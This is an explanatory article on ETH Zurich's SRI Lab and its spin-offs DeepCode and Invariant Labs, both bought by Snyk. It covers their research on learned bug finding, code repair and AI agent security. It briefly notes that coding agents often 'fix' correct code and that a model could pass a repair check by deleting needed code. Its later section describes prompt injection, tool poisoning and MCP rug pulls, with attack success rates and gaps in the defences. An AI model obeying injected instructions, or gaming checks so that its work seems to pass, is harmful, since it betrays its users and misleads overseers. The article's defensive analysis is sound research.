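# Martin Vechev's lab at ETH Zurich and the two companies it supplied to Snyk: DeepCode and Invariant Labs

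## The lab, the buyer and how to trace a product back to research

Martin Vechev is a professor of computer science at ETH Zurich. He leads the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab), whose members have co-founded six companies. Snyk, a Boston-based company that sells security software to programmers, bought two of them, DeepCode in 2020 and Invariant Labs in 2025. DeepCode used machine learning to find faults in code, and Invariant Labs built safeguards for AI agents. An AI agent is a large language model (an AI model that learns from large amounts of text and then writes text or code) that acts through tools, such as by reading mail or changing code.

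Both companies were called ETH spin-offs. That could mean that the software Snyk now sells came from ETH research, or only that the companies' founders once worked at the university. Readers need some background on the lab, the buyer and the Swiss rules on who owns what a university employee makes to tell which is true.

### Vechev and his lab

Vechev received his doctorate from the University of Cambridge in 2008. He was a research staff member at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in New York from 2007 to 2011, according to his biography at the SRI Lab. He came to ETH Zurich in 2012 and is now a full professor there. His research combines programming languages and artificial intelligence.

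The group started out as the Software Reliability Lab and first worked on program analysis, which uses automatic reasoning to work out what a program can and cannot do. Much of this is static analysis, which examines a program's text for faults without running it. The SRI Lab's news archive roughly shows how the work changed. Entries from around 2012 and 2013 are about programs that do several things at once, and about software that writes other software from a specification. From 2014 the group also worked on learning from code. It released JSNice, a tool trained on existing JavaScript programs, and in 2015 it helped to organise a seminar on "Programming with Big Code". By 2018 it was also certifying neural networks, which means proving that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. It also built verifiers for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and a programming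 language for quantum computers. The 2024 entries cover language models that contradict themselves, and attacks on the hidden statistical marks that identify AI-written text.

The SRI Lab now works mainly on language models. Its listed topics include their controllability, security, privacy and evaluation, as well as their use in mathematics and coding. It also still lists quantum computing and robustness certification. In March 2026 the group reported that when code is already correct, coding agents try to "fix" it more than half the time. One of its papers at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, is about automatically building tests for the security of code. Another measures sycophancy in theorem proving, meaning a model's readiness to go along with a false statement.

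DeepCode and Invariant Labs came out of the same lab at quite different stages of its research, so the links between DeepCode and ETH may not hold for Invariant Labs.

### The six spin-offs

The SRI Lab's spin-off page lists six companies and names a buyer for three of them. DeepCode's founding year below comes from Global University Venturing's *Snyk executes purchase of DeepCode*, Invariant Labs' from SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025), and LatticeFlow's from Vechev's biography. The other three companies were founded no later than the dates given.

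| Company | Founding year | Purpose | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChainSecurity | before 2020 | Audits smart contracts | PwC, an accounting and consulting firm (2020) |
| DeepCode | 2016 | Finds faults in program code with machine learning | Snyk (2020) |
| LatticeFlow | 2020 | Helps organisations build AI applications they can trust | none |
| Invariant Labs | 2024 | Makes AI agents secure and reliable | Snyk (2025) |
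| NetFabric | by 2024 | Monitors computer networks with AI | none |
| LogicStar | by 2024 | Repairs software faults with AI agents | none |

### Snyk

Snyk was founded in 2015. Customers use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own code, the open-source packages they use, containers (bundles for shipping programs) and server configuration files, according to CRN's *Snyk Strengthens Its Hand Against Emerging AI Threats With Acquisition*. The company signed its first commercial contract in March 2017. By that August it had $100,000 of annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, according to Contrary Research. Peter McKay, a board member, replaced co-founder Guy Podjarny as chief executive in 2019. When Snyk announced the DeepCode deal in 2020, it had just raised $200 million at a valuation of $2.6 billion. More recent news has been mixed, as in Tech.eu's *Snyk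 laid off over 200 employees, revenues top $300M* (2026). Snyk had also cut jobs before then.

DeepCode and Invariant Labs are two of the twelve companies that Snyk had bought by June 2025, according to the count in Knowles (2025), *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to boost AI-native app security*. Their share by value is unknown because Snyk did not disclose the price of either. Invariant Labs was the twelfth acquisition. The eleventh was Probely, a Portuguese firm that tests web applications and the interfaces between programs, as reported in CRN's *Snyk Expands API Security Testing With Acquisition Of Probely*. Before Probely, Snyk bought Helios, which captures security data from live applications, and earlier still Enso Security and Reviewpad. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that Snyk has bought another company since Invariant Labs.

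### What ETH owns, and how a company gets it

Under Article 36 of the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Federal Institutes of Technology* (1991), in the version in force in May 2025, ETH Zurich owns the intellectual property that its employees create in their official duties, except copyright. A professor therefore keeps the copyright in a paper. Copyright also covers programs, but the university has the exclusive right to use any program that an employee wrote on duty. The people who created the property are entitled to "an adequate share" of any profit from it. The article's wording covers professors and staff but not students without an employment contract, which could matter for a company that grew out of a master's thesis.

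Researchers who leave to start a company therefore normally need a licence to use the lab's code, which they negotiate with the university. The Swiss Federal Audit Office (EFK) examined how this works in practice, among other things, in *Querschnittsprüfung der Nebenbeschäftigungen mit Schwerpunkt Interessenkonflikte* (2023), an audit of outside activities and conflicts of interest. The auditors concluded that licence terms were not transparent enough across the federal institutes. Several people had told them that young companies should have a clearer view of the costs ahead.

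ETH changed its procedure in 2025 by adopting its first dedicated policy on equity and licensing, which lets founders choose an express licence with standard terms, according to the law firm Bär & Karrer (2025). The firm advised ETH on the policy, so its description of the result as "founder-friendly" may be slightly biased. Article 3a of the Act also allows ETH to hold shares in companies. ETH earns money from its licences, and from its shares when a spin-off is sold or goes public, according to the German higher-education magazine DUZ (2023). If ETH held a stake in DeepCode or Invariant Labs, it presumably gained from the sale.

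The "ETH Spin-off" label is separate from the licence. ETH protects the name and logo, and a company must meet the university's conditions to use them. This was the only label until 2025, but ETH now awards two, as *ETH Zurich sees record number of new companies* (2026) explains. An ETH Spin-off is a company whose business rests on research findings from the university. An ETH Start-up is one whose founders use what they learned while studying or working there but do not rely on ETH research findings. ETH recognised 24 spin-offs and 22 start-ups in 2025, after 37 spin-offs under the single label in 2024. It cautioned against comparing the years because some of the new start-ups would have counted as spin-offs under the old rules.

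DeepCode and Invariant Labs both got their label under the old, broader rules, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears. The label doesn't establish that they met the narrower definition, though they may well have.

### Four checks: people, method, rights and use

**People.** The first thing to examine is who moved from the lab to the company, and from the company to the buyer. Doctoral theses, affiliations on papers and employment dates are all evidence of this and are usually easy to find, but a founder's career does not show that any technology moved too. Benjamin Bichsel, for example, wrote a prize-winning thesis at the SRI Lab on high-level quantum programming and then became chief executive of NetFabric, which monitors computer networks. The lab has also published on networks, so there may be a technical link, but nobody could infer it from the thesis. According to *Dr. Veselin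 Raychev*, his staff page at the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, Raychev received a doctorate from ETH in 2016, co-founded DeepCode, was director of AI at Snyk and left for INSAIT in December 2023. His earlier career is no evidence about who has maintained the product since then.

The word "founder" is also ambiguous when applied to professors. When INSAIT announced the launch of LogicStar, it listed four founders. Three had operating jobs (chief executive, chief technology officer and chief architect), and the fourth, Vechev, was listed as "Adviser". A founder in the strict sense helps to set up the company and normally takes shares at the start. An adviser may also own shares, but may spend only an afternoon a month on the company and write none of its code. The SRI Lab carefully credits the six companies to "members from our group". In his biography, Vechev claims three (DeepCode,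 ChainSecurity and LatticeFlow), though he mentions no company founded after 2020. Snyk (2025) was less careful and described Invariant Labs as "led by" Marc Fischer, Luca Beurer-Kellner and two professors, Vechev and Florian Tramèr.

ETH owns what a professor invents as part of his official duties, so ownership of a piece of work can depend on whether he did it for the university or for the company. That distinction also affects how far to trust his later account of the company. The EFK pointed out that a professor with a stake in a spin-off has an interest in its commercial success, and that some of the federal institutions cap such stakes for this reason.

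The next step is to compare the methods the lab published with what the product does. The description has to be specific enough to identify a technique. Many labs and companies apply machine learning to code, so sharing that approach is almost no evidence of a link. An unusual shared component is stronger evidence. For example, in its DeepCode announcement, Snyk (2020) mentioned a custom solver for Datalog, a logic language in which researchers write rules about programs, and a reader can look for that solver in the lab's papers.

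A close match between a paper and a product does not show that they share code. The company's engineers may have rewritten everything from scratch, and a competitor may have built the same thing from the same paper. A paper that appears after the company's founding may also describe work that the company did first. A code repository whose history runs from the lab into the company would be nearly conclusive evidence that the product reused the lab's code. Without one, a statement by the engineers about what they reused is better evidence than a resemblance.

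**Rights.** The best evidence would be the licence contract, a patent or a record of ETH's shares, but licence terms and contracts of sale are rarely public. The Swiss law firm VISCHER advised Snyk on buying DeepCode, with a team that included a partner and a managing associate for intellectual property (*Snyk acquires DeepCode*, 2021). They presumably checked who owned the software, but their findings are private. Snyk does not mention a licence from ETH in either of its announcements, but this tells us very little because companies seldom put such things in a press release.

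A product could still draw on the lab's research without a licence agreement. Anyone may use an idea from a published paper if no patent covers it, or code released under an open-source licence if they follow its terms. A licence also doesn't prove that the product still contains the licensed code years later.

The remaining question is what the buyer runs and sells today. Technical manuals, release notes and published source code are good evidence, especially when dated. An acquirer's announcement is much weaker evidence because it is marketing and mostly concerns the future. In 2020 Snyk advertised DeepCode's technology as 10 to 50 times faster than unnamed "alternatives". In the same text, DeepCode's chief executive, Boris Paskalev, predicted that false positives, meaning alarms about code with nothing wrong in it, would fall to nearly zero.

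Repetition can make such statements look better supported than they are. CRN and Knowles, in their coverage of the Invariant Labs deal, repeat McKay's remarks from Snyk's press release, so the three texts count as one source for them. The university's pages also contain an unsupported claim. The SRI Lab says DeepCode's technology powers the "fastest, most accurate, and most comprehensive" set of security testing tools on the market, but gives no measurement. A product name alone is also weak evidence, since Snyk could replace the whole engine behind a brand and keep the old name.

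## Finding bugs by learning from public code: DeepCode, bought in 2020

DeepCode's product learned from the huge amount of code that programmers publish on sites such as GitHub. Much of this code solves the same problems. A learning system turns each program into a graph that connects related elements, such as a variable and the function that uses it, and learns which connections are common. When a new program departs from the usual pattern, the system flags the place and, ideally, suggests a repair.

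The SRI Lab's researchers, later together with DeepCode's employees, developed this approach through a series of systems published over about ten years. An early one, JSNice, doesn't look for bugs, but it is the clearest example of how a machine can learn from a graph of a program.

### JSNice: guessing the names of variables

Websites often send out JavaScript in a shrunken form, in which a tool has replaced descriptive variable names with single letters. The program still runs, but people can hardly read it. JSNice guesses the original names. Raychev, Vechev and Krause (2015), in *Predicting Program Properties from “Big Code”*, based it on a conditional random field, a statistical model that predicts many related things together. The model gives every possible set of names a probability:

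P(y | x) = exp(w · f(y, x)) / Z(x)

Here x is the program and y is one complete set of names for its unknown variables. The list f counts how often each pattern occurs when the program uses those names. A pattern consists of two names and the relation between them, such as a comparison of "i" with "len". The list w gives each pattern a weight, which is higher for patterns typical of real code. The score, w · f, is the sum of each count times its weight. Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every set of names, so JSNice can ignore it when searching for the best set.

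Suppose a program contains `q = text.length` and `while (p < q)`, and JSNice has to name p and q. The weights in this table are invented, and each variable has only two candidate names.

| Name for p | Name for q | Weight from `q = text.length` | Weight from `p < q` | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | len | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 43.4% |
| i | size | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 29.1% |
| k | size | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 14.4% |
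| k | len | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 13.1% |

If JSNice used only the line with `text.length`, it would name q "size", which has a higher weight there than "len". But the pair "i" and "len" has a high enough weight in comparisons to give those names the highest total weight.

A real program has too many combinations of names to try them all. JSNice starts with some set of names, goes through the variables trying a short list of likely names for each, and keeps a change only if it raises the score. This is fast, but the search can get stuck on a set of names that no small change improves, even though a better set exists.

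JSNice learns the weights from programs whose real names are known. In training, it guesses the names in one of these programs, then raises the weights of patterns in the real version and lowers those of patterns that appear only in the wrong guess. The aim is for the real names to score higher than any other set of names, by a margin that grows with the number of names the other set gets wrong.

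Raychev, Vechev and Krause trained JSNice on 324,501 files from GitHub and tested it on 2,710 files from BitBucket, to reduce the chance that the same code was in both sets. They shrank the test files with a standard tool, then had JSNice restore the names. It got 63.4% of them exactly right, but 25.3% were right with no prediction at all, because the shrinking tool leaves some names alone. Accuracy fell to 54.1% when they ignored the links between unknown variables, and to 54.5% when they trained on only a tenth of the data. Using the links therefore improved accuracy about as much as training on ten times as much code. JSNice also predicted whether a variable holds a number, text or some other type of data. Its type predictions were correct 81.6% of the time, and it recovered 66.9% of the types it was supposed to find.

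More than 30,000 developers used JSNice in its first week. It was not yet a bug finder, because an unusual name is not a fault. To find security faults, a system also needs rules about what a program must not do.

### Learning security rules

Many attacks get a website to run what a visitor types in. In cross-site scripting, for example, the attacker enters code where the site expects a name, and the code runs in a victim's browser. Taint analysis looks for such openings by following data through a program. Data enters at a *source*, such as a web form, and can do harm at a *sink*, such as the function that sends a page to the browser. The analysis raises an alarm if data can get from a source to a sink without passing through a *sanitizer* (a function that makes the data safe).

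The analysis requires a list of which functions are sources, sinks and sanitizers. In HackerNoon's *Meet the tool that automatically infers security vulnerabilities in Python code*, DeepCode's engineers explained that compiling this list by hand requires an expert to read the documentation of every framework, start again when a framework changes, and never forget an entry, because each omission can hide a vulnerability.

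Chibotaru, Bichsel and colleagues presented Seldon in *Scalable Taint Specification Inference with Big Code* (2019). The system learns most of the list from fewer than 300 hand-labelled entries and a large collection of Python programs. It turns the data flows in those programs into constraints. For instance, if data goes from a likely source to a likely sink, some function in between is probably a sanitizer. Seldon then looks for the roles that best fit all the constraints. Because the constraints are linear, standard solvers can handle a very large number of them.

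Seldon assigned roles to almost 7,000 of more than 210,000 candidate functions, and Chibotaru and colleagues estimated that 67% of these roles were correct. A function wrongly labelled as a sink causes false alarms, and one wrongly labelled as a sanitizer hides real faults. With the learned rules, their analyser flagged more than 20,000 violations in open-source projects, 97% of which it would otherwise have missed. The 97% figure comes from a comparison with a very short handwritten list, so it does not show how Seldon would do against a commercial product with years of handwritten rules.

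DeepCode added learned security rules to its product in January 2019, five months before the Seldon talk. Its engineers ran the public version on open-source web applications and reported 35 critical vulnerabilities, some in a Mozilla project. The rules found real faults, but the HackerNoon article does not give the number of false alarms the engineers had to discard.

### Repair and the move to language models

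Berabi, He and colleagues (2021) built *TFix* to fix faults automatically, treating repair as translation from faulty text to corrected text. They took a language model trained on ordinary prose and trained it further on corrections from GitHub. TFix covered 52 types of JavaScript error and removed the error in 67% of cases. It was a change of direction for the lab because it works on the program's text and needs no graph.

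TFix is given only the faulty line and three lines on either side. That is often enough to fix a simple slip but not a security fault, where the dangerous input may enter the program hundreds of lines earlier. *DeepCode AI Fix* (Berabi, Gronskiy and colleagues, 2024) brought back program analysis to solve this. Its method, CodeReduce, repeatedly deletes parts of a program and runs Snyk Code, Snyk's static analysis product, to check that it still raises the same alarm. In the end, little remains except the code that causes the alarm. The median file shrank from 878 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) to 79. A language model repairs the short version, and another program merges the change back into the full file.

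One example is a server that saves an uploaded file under whatever name the user sends. An attacker could put a directory path in the name and write to a folder that should be off limits. CodeReduce keeps the few lines that carry the file name from the request to the disk, and the repair adds one line that strips the directories from the name.

To train and test the system, Berabi and colleagues started from 380,000 candidate corrections in open-source projects, and human labellers checked more than 5,000 examples. The test examples came from projects whose licences forbid training on their code, so the language models had probably not seen them. The table gives the results for security faults that involve long flows of data, the hardest category. A repair counted as successful only if it cleared the alarm without causing a new one.

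| Model | Code it received | Alarm cleared, one try | Alarm cleared, five tries | Identical to the human fix, five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFix | 3 lines on either side | 15% | 54% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 50 lines on either side | 52% | 60% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | Reduced code | 75% | 80% | 3% |
| Mixtral, trained on the new examples | Reduced code | 42% | 82% | 20% |

CodeReduce clearly helped GPT-4 clear alarms. Snyk advertised the work in *More accurate than GPT-4* (2024), a title that needs some qualification. Mixtral, an open model, matched the human fix more often than GPT-4 did. But when GPT-4 also had the reduced code, it cleared the alarm on the first try far more often than Mixtral, which caught up only when both models had five tries.

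A deeper problem is that a repair counted as successful if it silenced Snyk Code's alarm, which a model can do by deleting code the program needs. Requiring an identical fix is too strict, because there is usually more than one good repair. Berabi and colleagues (2024) therefore treat the first measure as an upper bound and the second as a lower bound. For Mixtral with five tries, this puts the true success rate on these faults between 20% and 82%.

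### What Vechev expected in 2021

Vechev gave an interview to the European Research Council (ERC), the EU body that had funded some of the lab's work, between the sale of DeepCode and the publication of TFix. It was published in March 2021 as *Building the next generation AI systems*. His lab combined learning with symbolic search, which works through possibilities by explicit rules. Asked whether this approach could still compete with GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had released in 2020, Vechev said it was "significantly superior" to anything GPT-3 could do or would be able to do with its current approach. He said GPT-3 could produce statistically likely answers but failed completely at tasks that needed abstraction and reasoning. He also thought that artificial general intelligence, able to perform any task a human can, was "still decades away".

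The comparison with GPT-3 soon became outdated. TFix, which came out four months later, was a pre-trained language model, and by 2024 the repair work depended entirely on such models. General-purpose models have since become good at both detecting and repairing bugs. Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025), in *Secure Coding with AI*, gave three of them files with 56 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and C#. GPT-5 detected and repaired 44. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 detected slightly more but repaired 42 and 43 respectively. All the files contained faults, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026), the strongest model repaired 90% of insecure samples.

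Vechev's case for combining learning with program analysis has held up better. CodeReduce improved GPT-4's results by 23 percentage points on the hardest faults, although later models may need less help finding the relevant lines. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* also warns of partial fixes, in which a model removes the insecure code without adding the defence that should replace it. A separate analyser could catch some of these.

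His forecast that general AI was "decades" away can't be proven wrong yet, but it now looks much too long because one of his reasons for it no longer holds. He said that AI could only do programming tasks where the language and the task had been fixed in advance. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 repaired JavaScript after seeing two examples, and in some runs none, and the models that Belozerov and colleagues tested worked across three languages.

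### The company and its sale

Vechev and his doctoral student Veselin Raychev built a prototype in 2013, according to Global University Venturing. They founded DeepCode in 2016 with Boris Paskalev, its chief executive.

DeepCode's central idea is older than BIGCODE, the €1.5 million grant to Vechev at ETH that the ERC's interview credits with producing the company. The grant came from a 2015 funding call, so it can't have paid for the 2013 prototype. Vechev also named JSNice among the project's systems, but the tool was already public when the paper on it appeared in January 2015. The grant may well have paid for improving it.

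DeepCode raised at least $5.2 million, including 1.1 million Swiss francs in an early round and $4 million in an August 2019 round led by the venture capital firm Earlybird. A year later the company was for sale. Startupticker.ch's *London and Swiss-based deeptech startups merge to support over 1.5 million developers* explains, citing a blog post by Earlybird, that DeepCode would have needed several more years to bring its product to market, partly because the team's strengths lay outside commercial work.

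DeepCode already had a tool that open-source projects and commercial teams of up to 30 developers could use for free. It presumably lacked a way to sell to large customers, which Snyk had. Earlybird had invested in DeepCode, so it had some interest in making the sale look sensible, but its explanation is plausible.

Snyk announced the purchase, at an undisclosed price, on 23 September 2020. The deal closed on 5 November, according to VISCHER.

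### From the lab to Snyk Code

DeepCode easily passes the people check. Raychev went from the lab to the company and then to Snyk. Victor Chibotaru, first author on the Seldon paper, worked at DeepCode in 2019 and at Snyk in 2024. Berkay Berabi, first author on TFix, also joined Snyk, where he worked on CodeReduce. Raychev and Paskalev have since left Snyk and helped found LogicStar.

The evidence on method is also good, and it shows the lab and the company doing research together by 2019 rather than a simple transfer from university to company. Seldon learns sources, sinks and sanitizers from public code, and DeepCode's engineers described their product in almost the same terms. Two of Seldon's four authors worked at DeepCode and two at ETH, and the product came out before the paper. A second paper in the same conference session, on how functions in a library affect one another's data, had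 the same split. The papers don't show who had which idea. The collaboration continued after the sale. *DeepCode AI Fix* had six authors, three of whom worked at Snyk, and Vechev was still at ETH.

Greater Zurich Area, the region's business promotion agency, quotes ETH as saying that a human could examine DeepCode's model and change it. That description fits learned security rules, since an engineer can read a list of sinks and delete a wrong one, but not the language models that now write the repairs.

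Other parts of the product are less closely linked to these papers. Snyk credited the tool's real-time analysis to its custom Datalog solver. JSNice searches for names step by step, and Seldon uses standard solvers for linear problems, so neither accounts for the Datalog solver. DeepCode's engineers may have built it themselves.

The public record settles very little about who owned the rights to the technology. ETH normally owns what its employees invent, but that would not cover work that Chibotaru or Raychev did as employees of DeepCode. The lab also gave away some of its software. Bielik, Raychev and Vechev (2015), in *Programming with "Big Code"*, released Nice2Predict, the general framework behind JSNice, and the lab later published TFix's code, data and trained models. If Nice2Predict's release terms allowed commercial use, DeepCode could have used it like anyone else. Outsiders also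 used the lab's published ideas, as when *InspectJS* (2021) adapted Seldon's approach to JavaScript, so buying DeepCode did not give Snyk exclusive access to the method.

The link between DeepCode and a current product, Snyk Code, is unusually clear. Snyk (2021) reported that it had launched Snyk Code and completed the DeepCode purchase in the same financial year. Its 2024 post on CodeReduce dates the launch to 2021 and says that Snyk Code had the DeepCode AI engine from the start. The two dates may refer to a first release and a wider one. TechSpective's *Unlocking the Future of Enterprise Security with AI-Powered Innovation* (2024), which draws on an interview with Snyk's chief executive, Peter McKay, also calls DeepCode's technology the core of Snyk Code. These accounts all come directly or indirectly from Snyk, but *DeepCode AI Fix* supports them with technical detail, including a list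 of the 156 checks that Snyk Code ran on JavaScript in January 2024.

The claim that Snyk Code earns over $100 million a year comes from a press release of 2 October 2024. In it, Snyk (2024) put the product's annual recurring revenue at $100 million, about a third of the company's total, and used the word "passes" in the headline. Sacra's *Snyk at $326M ARR growing 7% YoY* (2026), an outside estimate, put the share at roughly 40% in February 2026, which would be about $130 million. These figures don't show how much of that revenue Snyk owes to the lab. McKay told TechSpective that Snyk Code grew mainly because AI coding tools spread and companies wanted to check what those tools wrote.

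Revenue also doesn't measure accuracy. Berabi and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that Snyk Code still raised false alarms in certain corner cases, four years after Paskalev had predicted that they would fall to nearly zero. Their 5,000 examples can't show how common false alarms are, because the labellers kept only real alarms. The examples also exclude faults that Snyk Code missed, because each example began with an alarm. Measuring missed faults requires programs whose faults are known from another source, and the result is most credible when someone other than Snyk runs the test.

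## Guarding AI agents: Invariant Labs, bought in 2025

Snyk Code examines a program before it runs. That isn't enough for an AI agent, which decides what to do as it runs, partly based on what it has just read. Invariant Labs therefore built software that checks an agent's actions while the agent is running, and a scanner for the tools it can use.

### How text can take over an agent

A language model receives the user's request and the material it is working on as a single stream of text. It has no formal way to tell instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explained in *AgentDojo*. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides a command in something the agent will read, such as an email or web page. If the agent follows it, the attacker can use the agent's tools with the user's permissions, for example to forward private mail.

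Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers the agent a set of tools, each with a name and a plain-language description, and the agent reads the descriptions to choose between them. In *tool poisoning*, an attacker hides a command in a description, so it can affect the agent even if the agent never uses that tool. In an *MCP rug pull*, a server changes a description after the user has approved it. Snyk credits Invariant Labs with coining both terms.

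### LMQL: constraining what a model writes

Before they ran Invariant, Marc Fischer and Luca Beurer-Kellner worked with Vechev on making a model's output follow a fixed form. *Prompting Is Programming* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2022) introduced LMQL, a programming language for prompts. A programmer writes text with gaps for the model to fill and adds constraints, such as limiting an answer to three words or to options from a given list.

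A model writes one token at a time, after giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. LMQL turns the constraints into a mask, m, which is 1 for each token that is allowed at that point and 0 for all others. It then computes new probabilities:

p′(t) = m(t) · p(t) / Σ m(u) · p(u)

Dividing by the sum over all tokens u makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the answer must be "yes" or "no", and the model gives "perhaps" 50%, "yes" 30% and "no" 20%. The mask removes "perhaps". Dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.5, gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%.

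Computing the mask is the hard part because people write constraints in terms of words, and a word may consist of several tokens. LMQL evaluates each constraint on the unfinished text and excludes tokens that would break it. This also reduces calls to the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reported cost savings of 26–85% on models that charge by use, with equal or better accuracy.

LMQL doesn't protect an agent from prompt injection. It can limit the agent to recipients in the company address book, but it can't detect whether the user or a malicious web page prompted the agent's choice.

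### AgentDojo: measuring the problem

AgentDojo tests whether agents finish their work and resist injected commands. It has four simulated environments filled with invented data. Each includes ordinary user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and attacker goals, such as booking the most expensive hotel in Paris. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which produces 629 security cases.

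| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

An ordinary program checks the agent's answer and what changed in the environment to determine whether the agent and the attacker each succeeded. Some earlier tests used a language model as the judge, but an injection that takes over the agent might take over the judge too.

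Debenedetti and colleagues found that the models of 2024 solved less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 47.7% of the time when the injected text addressed the model and the user by their correct names. If the attacker got either name wrong, the rate fell to about 23%. Attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker controlled so much of the tools' output there.

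More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task, as they did at the user's, so a model could have a low attack success rate just because it was bad at carrying out tasks.

One simple and effective defence had the agent choose the tools it needed before reading anything untrusted, then lose access to the rest. This cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%. An agent that only has to summarise mail, for instance, can't send any. But in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. Another defence, a separate model that looked for injections, raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

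These figures are out of date because newer models have replaced all the ones tested, but researchers still use the benchmark. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on all four environments and found that they behaved very differently from one another. The study examined whether comparisons between models hold up when the route of attack changes. Its title suggests that they often don't, in which case a good AgentDojo score is weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

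### Guardrails: checking what an agent does

A separate program enforces the rules in Invariant's Guardrails, so an injected command can't make the model ignore them. The developer first routes the agent's traffic through Gateway, a program that relays messages between the agent, the language model and the tools. According to Invariant Labs, this only requires changing the web addresses in the agent's settings. Gateway records the messages, tool calls and results in order. It checks this record against the rules before and after each request, and stops the request if a rule matches.

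A rule can refer to one action or to a sequence of them. Take the rule that an agent which has read an outside web page may not then send mail outside the company. An employee asks the agent to look up a caterer's menu, send it to a colleague and write to the caterer to book lunch. Guardrails would check the three tool calls like this:

| Tool call | Outside page read earlier? | Mail to an outside address? | Result |
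|---|---|---|---|
| Open the caterer's web page | No | No | Allowed |
| Send the menu to a colleague | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Send the booking to the caterer | Yes | Yes | Blocked |

The menu was harmless and the employee wanted the booking sent, but the rule blocks it anyway. Because such rules stop attacks without having to recognise them, their main drawback is that they also stop legitimate work that follows the same sequence.

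A developer can loosen the rule. *Invariant Guardrails*, Invariant Labs' page for the software package, includes a version that blocks the email only if a detector scores the web page high enough for prompt injection. The caterer would probably get the booking, but the protection would then depend on the detector, which can miss an attack.

The rules resemble the taint analysis that Vechev's lab had used for ordinary programs, with the web page as the source and the outgoing mail as the sink. Taint analysis follows data through a program's instructions, but nobody can reliably trace which sentence in a language model's input led to which action. So Guardrails uses the order of events, treating anything the agent does after reading the page as possibly influenced by it.

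Even a strict rule leaves gaps. The rule in the example covers mail but not messages posted in a public chat. An injected command could also travel in the mail to the colleague, whose agent has not read any outside page. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a case that no rule about sequences would catch, in which a hotel's listing gets the agent to recommend that hotel. The agent gives the user bad advice without making a forbidden call.

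Developers can also get the rules wrong. Invariant Labs made a mistake in a sample rule meant to block mail to addresses outside "ourcompany.com". Because of misplaced square brackets, the rule checks only the first character after the @ sign and allows the mail if that character appears in "ourcompany.com". It would block mail to a Gmail address but allow it to Yahoo or Outlook. Another sample in the same announcement has the correct pattern.

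The announcement doesn't include measurements of how many attacks Guardrails stops or how much legitimate work it blocks. AgentDojo would be a natural way to measure both.

### The scanner

Guardrails acts while an agent is working. Invariant's other main security tool, MCP-scan, looks for poisoned tools beforehand. Snyk now calls it Agent Scan, and Snyk's manual describes how it works:

1. It searches the computer for the configuration files of known agents, such as Claude Code and Cursor, to find which MCP servers they use. It also looks for skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent can load for a particular job.
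2. It connects to each server and retrieves the descriptions of its tools. For servers that run on the user's own computer, it has to start them first, and it asks for permission to do so.
3. It checks the descriptions for hidden commands and other risks, partly on the computer and partly through Snyk's online service.
4. It reports what it found to the user. Companies can also have it run regularly in the background and send the results to their security team.

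The second step is risky because starting a malicious server runs the attacker's code. Snyk recommends scanning untrusted configurations inside an isolated environment. In the third step, Snyk receives the tools' names and descriptions, though according to the manual, the scanner doesn't store or log what the tools are used for.

When Invariant owned the scanner, the tool could also relay an agent's live traffic and apply Guardrails rules to it, according to Invariant Labs. Snyk's manual no longer lists the command for this. The scanner can find a suspicious tool description, but it can't stop a trusted tool from returning a web page with injected instructions.

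### From ETH to Invariant Labs

Invariant Labs was active before ETH recognised it as a spin-off. The AgentDojo paper of June 2024 lists the company as an affiliation, and on 25 July the company published a proposal for putting hard constraints on agents, according to Invariant Labs' list of posts. On 12 August, Fischer (2024) announced in *ETH Spin-Off* that the company had become an official ETH spin-off and said it built on the founding team's research at the university. Snyk announced the purchase on 24 June 2025 and did not disclose the price.

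Marc Fischer and Luca Beurer-Kellner, two of the four people usually named in connection with Invariant Labs, wrote the LMQL paper with Vechev at ETH and then became the company's chief executive and chief technology officer. The roles of the other two, professors Vechev and Florian Tramèr, are less clear. Snyk's announcement listed them among the company's leaders, but Invariant Labs' team page lists both as advisers. The team page is probably the better guide to who did the daily work. Neither source shows whether the two professors were founders.

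Tramèr's separate research group at ETH, the SPY Lab, deserves much of the credit for AgentDojo. Tramèr and the first two authors, Edoardo Debenedetti and Jie Zhang, listed only ETH as their affiliation. The other three, including Fischer and Beurer-Kellner, listed both ETH and Invariant Labs. Vechev was not an author, and the SPY Lab hosts the code. But Snyk's research arm, Snyk Labs (2025), described AgentDojo as Invariant's project when reporting that the benchmark had won first prize in the SafeBench competition. That description could lead readers to credit Vechev's lab with work that came largely from another group.

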